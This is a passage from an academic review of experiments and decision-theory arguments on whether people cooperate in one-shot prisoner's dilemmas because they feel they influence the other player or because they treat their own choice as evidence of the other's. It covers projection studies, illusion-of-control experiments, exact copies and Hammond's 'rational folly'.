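The ratings bear more directly on similarity, and they loosely predicted choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rates of low and high raters differed by 18 percentage points, which was only just significant (p = 0.048). Fischer and Savranevski split the ratings at the middle of the scale, which tests whether cooperation rises with similarity but not whether individuals cooperate when their estimate passes the threshold. If the marks on the line were match probabilities, nobody in the lower half should have cooperated, since both thresholds were above one half, but almost half of them did. A rating of how similar two players' thought processes are is probably a poor measure of the chance that they make the same choice, but in that case the result is also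 weak support for the exact rule.

### Did the similarity come first?

The students rated how similar their partners were after choosing whether to cooperate. A student who had cooperated had some reason to hope that her partner thought as she did, since otherwise she had probably lost money, so she may have rated her partner as similar because she had cooperated. The number of matching answers in the guessing task would be a better predictor to test, because the students gave those answers before they saw the game. The number of matches correlated only moderately with the similarity ratings (r = 0.37).

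Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee raised the same problem about expectations in 1977, using a dilemma that groups played for money. Defectors expected much more defection than cooperators did. The players' predictions also varied more than those of observers who made no choice, which suggests that choosing had made the players' expectations diverge. Some of this divergence may have been self-justification, but a sensible person would also treat their own choice as evidence of what others would do. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, calls such evidential reasoning relatively uncontroversial once a person has chosen. Krueger's theory also requires players to anticipate, before choosing, that each option would leave them with a different expectation, and to choose accordingly.

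Expecting to cooperate can also make a partner seem more similar. Toma and Woltin describe two experiments in which people attributed their own traits to a partner more strongly when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In later studies from the same group, people projected their traits onto a partner only when joint success looked likely. These experiments concerned personality traits rather than choices in a dilemma, so they do not show that Fischer and Savranevski's ratings worked this way. But they suggest that a correlation between similarity and cooperation is not enough to show that similarity causes cooperation, since the effect could also run the other way.

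### Similarity or goodwill

Even if similarity leads people to cooperate, it may do so through affection, loyalty or trust. Krueger and colleagues asked 250 students in Switzerland to imagine a game in which a volunteer receives one electric shock and spares the other player, but both receive two shocks if neither volunteers. When the other player was the person closest to them, 87% volunteered, compared with 68% for a superficial acquaintance. People expect a close friend to choose as they would, and an evidential reasoner who thinks the two choices are more likely than not to match should volunteer. But people also want to spare a close friend a shock.

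Group membership is ambiguous in the same way. People expect members of their own groups to behave as they do, but they also like them more and are more willing to help them. They may also engage in team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do and then does her part. Krueger objects that some experiments psychologists cite as evidence of team reasoning fit evidential reasoning equally well. This is fair, but it means those experiments are not evidence for his theory over team reasoning either.

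Segal and Hershberger reported in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins. This may not show how similarity affects cooperation in a one-shot game, because the twins played many rounds and could reward or punish each other's earlier choices. Twins also have a lifetime of affection and a shared future outside the laboratory.

A more promising approach is to remove goodwill as a motive while keeping the players similar. Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017) did this in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, with 93 students at Durham University. Of these, 44 played each other. The other 49 played against choices the first group had already made, and knew that the first group would receive nothing from the new game. Their cooperation could not benefit anyone else, but the opponent's move still came from a fellow student who had faced the same decision.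 An evidential reasoner has the same reason to cooperate in both groups, while someone motivated purely by kindness has a reason only in the first.

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of £7, £5, £1 and £0, which put the threshold at 0.64. Of the 44 students with a live counterpart, 12 (27%) cooperated, compared with 11 (22%) of the 49 without one. Cox and colleagues conclude that concern for others is not the main driver of cooperation in such games.

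The result gives projection some support, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points more cooperation in the group without a counterpart to about 22 points more in the group with one. Goodwill could therefore account for most of the 27% or for none of it, and the interval easily includes the 13-point gap that Karpus and colleagues found in the United States. Cox and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least 1,000 students per group to detect a difference as small as theirs. They also did not ask the 11 students why they had cooperated when nobody else could gain. Some may have expected similar students to have made the same choice, and others may have misunderstood the game or followed a habit from ordinary life, where cooperating usually helps someone.

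### A game in which projection fails

If people project in general, the effect should also appear in games other than dilemmas. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami make such predictions possible by formalizing the idea. Their social projection function specifies what a player expects the others to do for each strategy she might choose. Others belong to her in-group if that expectation changes with her strategy, and to her out-group if it does not. In an evidential equilibrium, every player chooses what is best given her own function, even if her expectations turn out to be wrong. Two players who each expect the other to copy them will both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If only the first expects this, and the second expects cooperation whatever he does, the first cooperates and the second defects.

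Berger tested the version in which each player expects the others to adopt exactly the same strategy as they do, including any randomising. In the experiment, 434 students in eleven classes in Vienna chose between a low and a high cash prize. Only the prize that fewer people in the class chose was paid out, to one randomly selected person who had chosen it. The prizes were €50 and €60 in some classes and €20 and €100 in the others.

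A student who expects everyone to copy her cannot gain by picking one prize for certain, because the whole class would pick it too and she would be in the majority. She does better to imagine everyone randomising. Most students should choose the low prize so that the high prize is paid out, but some must choose the high prize to collect it. The best probability of choosing the low prize is about 77%. The share who actually chose it was 41% when the prizes were €50 and €60, and 25% when they were €20 and €100.

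Supposing that only some students reasoned this way does not explain the results either. In the ordinary Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy, 49% and 43% would choose the low prize. If even a minority of students projected, the observed figures should have been above those levels, but both were below.

Berger does not think this refutes projection in the prisoner's dilemma. Projection is a rule of thumb, most plausible when it needs no hard calculation. Comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection is easy, but almost no one could work out the best probability for a whole class to use in the two minutes Berger allowed. The Nash equilibrium, which is just as hard to calculate, also predicted the choices badly.

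The excuse is reasonable but incomplete. A student drawn to the €100 could suspect, without any mathematics, that her classmates were too, and that she would have a better chance with the €20. Three quarters of the students in those classes still chose the €100. Most of them apparently failed to make Buresh's simple inference from his own inclination to other people's, or failed to act on it.

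## Whether players think they influence the other, and whether evidence alone is a reason

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player may cooperate because she feels that she influences her opponent, or only because she takes her own choice as a sign of the opponent's. Experimenters have tried to tell these reasons apart by changing when the opponent moves or why the two players' choices tend to match.

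### Moving first, unseen

An illusion of control is a false belief that one's act influences an outcome. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who coined the term, reported in 1975 that people were less willing to sell or swap a lottery ticket if they had picked it themselves than if someone had assigned it to them. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) describes this finding as highly influential. But people might keep a ticket they picked because they dread giving away a winner, not because they think it has a better chance of winning. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) mentions an example closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which people bet more on a coin about to be flipped than on one that had already landed out of sight. The odds are the same, but there is no outcome left to influence once the coin has landed.

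Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied this idea to the game. One player chose first, and the second chose without learning what the first had done. According to Daley and Sadowski, people cooperated more when they moved first than when they moved second. A first mover cannot influence an opponent who never sees her move, but she may feel that she can, whereas a second mover knows that the other choice is already fixed. A player's choice is equally good evidence about a like-minded opponent in either position, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate equally often in both. A kind player also has no reason to be kinder when moving first. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that players feel they can influence the other, and it resembles Hristova and Grinberg's weaker finding about a computer that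 had chosen its moves in advance.

### Why the choices match

Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010), in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, tested timing again and also varied the reason for the match. They analysed the answers of 111 students, who each read six business stories with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In one, the student was an official at the Bank of Japan deciding whether to buy dollars or euros. The official's profits were:

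| | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
|---|---|---|
| **Official buys dollars** | $1 billion | $50 million |
| **Official buys euros** | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

Buying euros dominates, so buying dollars is the cooperative choice. In all six stories, the competitor's choice had matched the student's 90% of the time in the past. For someone who treats this as evidence, buying dollars is worth 0.9 × $1 billion + 0.1 × $50 million, or $905 million. Buying euros is worth 0.9 × $100 million + 0.1 × $1.2 billion, or $210 million. The similarity threshold is 0.56 here and no higher than 0.63 in the other stories, so an evidential reasoner who took the 90% at face value would cooperate in all six.

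In two of the stories, the competitor waited for the student's character to announce a choice and responded to it. In two others, both decided independently using the same sort of data, and the last two gave no reason for the match. A causal decision theorist should cooperate only if the competitor responds to her. Students chose the dominant option 51% of the time when the competitor responded, 64% when both used the same sort of data, and 66% when the story gave no reason. The differences were significant, so students paid some attention to whether they had influence.

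In the stories without a responsive competitor, half the students read that the competitor chose at the same time and half that the competitor chose afterwards. The two groups defected at similar rates, with no significant difference. This fails to replicate Morris and colleagues' result, although it is not strong evidence against it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that students who had read other stories that described an influence may have assumed they would be told about any that existed. Earlier stories also affected later choices. When a story gave no reason for the match, students who had first read about a responsive competitor chose the dominant option 56% of the time, compared with 71% for the others.

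The students' written explanations predicted their choices much better. In the two stories that gave no reason, students whose explanations implied that they could influence the competitor chose the dominant option 12% and 4% of the time, compared with 94% and 82% for those who wrote about a shared cause. But students wrote these explanations after choosing, and "so that my competitor would do the same" is an obvious way to justify having cooperated.

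The explanations also suggest that some people cooperate without any illusion of influencing the other player. In one of the same-data stories, 29% of students said they had weighted the payoffs by their probabilities. About four in five of them cooperated, roughly 26 people, and they made up about two thirds of the cooperators in that story. They may have multiplied by 90% without much thought, but they did what evidential decision theory recommends, and nothing in the story suggested that they could influence anyone.

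Each reason for the match had its own two stories, so the stories might have produced some of the differences. Robinson and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment by giving 109 students the same story, about a French winery owner who had to set a high or a low price. The owner and a competitor had followed the same pricing strategy in nine years out of ten. Some students also read that the competitor waited for the owner's price and followed it, some read that both set prices by the quality of the wine, and the rest were given no explanation. On a scale from 0 (certain to cooperate) to 100 (certain to defect), students who worked silently averaged 60 when the competitor followed their price and 79 when both went by quality. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

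Other students spoke their thoughts aloud while deciding. They were more cooperative, perhaps because they knew someone would hear their reasons, and their averages of 36 and 42 did not differ significantly. About a fifth planned to influence the competitor. One reasoned, "So I might want to make him charge a high price". This plan makes sense if the competitor follows the owner's price, but some students who had read no reason for the match planned the same thing. These students come closest to showing an illusion of control, although a competitor who has matched one's prices for nine years out of ten may well be following them. The researchers also had a category for students who expected the competitor to act as they did in similar circumstances, but it does not appear among the strategies they charted, so if students were projecting, few said so.

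### What the stories leave open

No money depended on any of these choices. A choice really does influence a competitor who sees it and responds to it, so cooperating with one involves no illusion and is the right choice according to both causal and evidential decision theory. About half the students defected even then, which suggests that many ignored the 90% or didn't see what followed from it. Similarly, Hashimoto, Naganobu and colleagues (2025), in *Reluctance to initiate cooperation*, found that participants were reluctant to cooperate first where the partner could see it, even though doing so made mutual cooperation more likely.

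In the same-data stories, the officials' choices can match most of the time without giving either official an evidential reason to buy dollars. Suppose the economic data always favour one currency or the other, and each official follows them 95% of the time, with independent lapses. Their choices then match 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of the time. But an official who has seen that the data favour dollars will think her competitor is 95% likely to buy dollars, whichever currency she buys herself. Buying dollars is then worth about $953 million to her and buying euros $1,145 million. If the data favour euros, the figures are about $98 million and $155 million. She should buy euros in either case, even as an evidential decision theorist, because she has already learned from the data everything her choice could reveal about her competitor's.

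The students did not know which currency the data favoured, so they could not follow the data as the officials in the story had, and they had little reason to expect the 90% to apply to their own choices. The currency story also said that the past matches had arisen "by chance", which gave little reason to expect them to continue. An evidential reasoner could therefore have consistently chosen to defect in these stories. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, since students cooperated no more often in the stories that gave no reason and did not mention chance.

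### Choices as interventions

Two of the researchers had already proposed a theory that predicts more cooperation with a responsive competitor. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006), they argue that people think of a deliberate choice as an intervention, an act that sets something from outside, so that it no longer indicates its usual causes. For example, a low barometer reading is a sign of a storm, but not if someone has just pushed the needle down.

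*Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) uses a causal diagram to explain how this works. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects. If shared data influence both officials, an arrow runs from the data to each choice. An official who treats her choice as an intervention removes the arrow leading to it. She then ignores the match between her choice and her competitor's, and considers only the competitor's overall rate of buying dollars. If that rate is 50%, buying dollars is worth $525 million and buying euros $650 million. If the competitor instead responds to her, an arrow runs from her choice to the competitor's. Treating her choice as an intervention doesn't remove this arrow, because it leads away from her choice.

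Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, report four experiments that support the theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a situation rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions.

If people always reasoned this way, they would never cooperate merely because their choice was a sign that the other player would cooperate too. But Hagmayer and Sloman themselves discuss self-deception as a case in which people draw faulty causal inferences. The students who kept their arms in cold water to get good news about their hearts plainly did not discount their endurance as evidence just because they had chosen it. Experiments on how people reason also leave open how they should reason. According to *Intervenionist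 decision theory without interventions*, the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that evidential and causal decision theorists could use the same formula for expected value and disagree only about whether an act counts as an intervention.

### The argument for cooperating

The case for cooperating on evidence alone has three premises:

1. My choice is evidence of what you will choose.
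2. I should value an act by the outcomes it indicates, whether or not it causes them.
3. The probability that our choices match is above the similarity threshold.

It follows that I should cooperate.

Causal decision theorists reject premise 2. In a 1978 passage that Hammond quotes, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper describe a person who wants to produce a sign of something good while knowing that doing so won't bring it about. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, with each player's choice serving as the prediction of the other's. The objection is easier to see if the official has a friend who knows what the competitor bought. The friend would advise buying euros either way, for a gain of $200 million if the competitor bought dollars and $50 million if the competitor bought euros. The official knows this without hearing the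 advice, so buying dollars seems perverse.

An evidential decision theorist can answer that people who ignore this advice tend to end up richer. Hammond illustrates the point with a different version of Newcomb's problem. The chooser first takes the $1,000 from the open box and then decides whether to bet it that the closed box contains $1 million. The predictor has filled the closed box if the prediction was that she would bet, and left it empty otherwise. She receives the contents of the closed box whether or not she bets, so the possible winnings are the same as in the original problem. The bet is tempting because it pays a thousand to one and almost always wins, but a causal decision theorist would say that she gains nothing by staking the money, and that those who bet are richer only because the predictor had already filled their boxes.

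The philosopher Jon Elster went further in 1985 and called evidential thinking magical, because "the tail believes it can wag the dog". Krueger, who quotes the remark, replies that the argument is purely diagnostic. This answers Elster well, because a player who takes her choice only as a sign need not believe anything false. But it doesn't answer Lewis, who could agree that her choice is a sign and still object to her using it to weigh the payoffs.

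Even an evidential decision theorist can object to Premise 1. By the time a player decides, she usually has some idea of what she is inclined to do. If similar people choose alike because they have similar inclinations, her inclination is already evidence about her opponent, and acting on it may give her no further evidence. She is like the official who has seen the data. In Hofstadter's game, Scott Buresh was in this position when he predicted the others' choices from his own leanings and then defected.

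One reply is that an inclination doesn't settle a choice. Two people who both feel drawn to cooperate may still decide against it, and if they reason alike, they will tend to make the same decision. A player's final decision can therefore give her evidence about her opponent's choice that her first inclination did not. But this reply works only if her opponent resembles her in how she gets from an inclination to a decision, including how she responds to this objection. People rarely know that much about a stranger. Even if we grant premise 2, the argument probably justifies much less cooperation between strangers than experimenters observe.

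### Exact copies

The argument is far stronger if the opponent is an exact copy of the player, in an identical room with identical information. The copy will have every doubt and last-minute thought that the player has. With payoffs of $10, $8, $2 and $0, either both will get $8 or both will get $2, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates.

A causal decision theorist still defects. Her choice does not affect the copy's, and she earns $2 more by defecting whichever choice the copy makes. Many people find this hard to accept because she will never defect while the copy cooperates. The causal decision theorist replies that this outcome never occurs because the two are alike, not because her choice affects the copy.

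Hammond discusses identical twins who each expect the other to make the same choice, and a variant J. V. Howard published in 1988 in which the players are computer programs that can read each other. A program can check whether its opponent is an exact copy and cooperate only if it is. Hammond considers cooperation between two such programs rational. A causal decision theorist can agree, because the programs influence each other, unlike copies in separate rooms. If one programmer rewrites her program so that it always defects, the other program will detect the difference and defect too, and she will earn $2 instead of $8.

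### Rational folly

Quasi-magical thinking might be good for a group even if it is a mistake for each member. Hammond calls this possibility "rational folly" and explores it in a game with a very large number of players, where each player always does better by defecting. Quasi-magical thinkers in this game expect a larger share of the others to cooperate if they themselves cooperate. Players who don't think this way all defect.

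Suppose each person's payoff is her average from playing the $10, $8, $2 and $0 game against everyone else. If a share γ of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 8γ dollars and a defector 8γ + 2. Let ρ be the share of quasi-magical thinkers. In the case most favorable to cooperation, each of them expects all the others like her to cooperate if she does and nobody to cooperate if she doesn't. She therefore expects 8ρ dollars from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she cooperates if ρ is above one quarter. If half the population thinks this way, cooperators earn $4 and defectors $6, which is more than the $2 each person would earn if everyone defected.

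But any one of the cooperators could have earned $6 by defecting, since a single person has almost no effect on γ. So the benefit to the group gives her no self-interested reason to cooperate. Sometimes the group does better if not everyone cooperates. Hammond's example is voting, where beyond some point the burden of another person voting outweighs what her vote contributes.

Hammond admits that quasi-magical beliefs involve a kind of self-deception that should make economists uncomfortable, and suggests studying whether evolution could sustain them. In the example above, defectors always earn $2 more than cooperators. If people copied whoever earned most, quasi-magical thinking would tend to die out unless quasi-magical thinkers mostly met one another.

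### Why choices alone do not settle the matter

In Daley and Sadowski's model of such players, each believes that the opponent will match her choice with probability α and choose independently with probability 1 − α. With the same four payoffs, cooperation earns her $6 more than defection if the opponent matches her and $2 less if the opponent chooses independently. She therefore cooperates if 6α > 2(1 − α), which again means α must be above one quarter. Here α could measure either how much influence she feels she has or how much she infers from the opponent's similarity to her. Daley and Sadowski point out that both would produce the same behaviour in the games they model.

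Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment in which more people took the selfish option when the opponent was passive and had no choice to make. This suggests that some ordinary cooperation depends on the opponent's choice and not only on concern for the opponent. But the experiment can't distinguish felt influence from inference, because a passive opponent leaves players nothing to influence and nothing to predict. Letting one player move first, unseen by the other, does distinguish them, so it matters that Robinson and colleagues could not reproduce the effect.

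Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether premise 2 is true. If every cooperator were a clear-headed evidential reasoner, Lewis could say that they were all making the same mistake. If they all had an illusion of control, an evidential decision theorist could say that some of them had made the right choice for a bad reason. Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as an error, but they acknowledge that their approach presupposes this, and they take no side in the philosophers' dispute.
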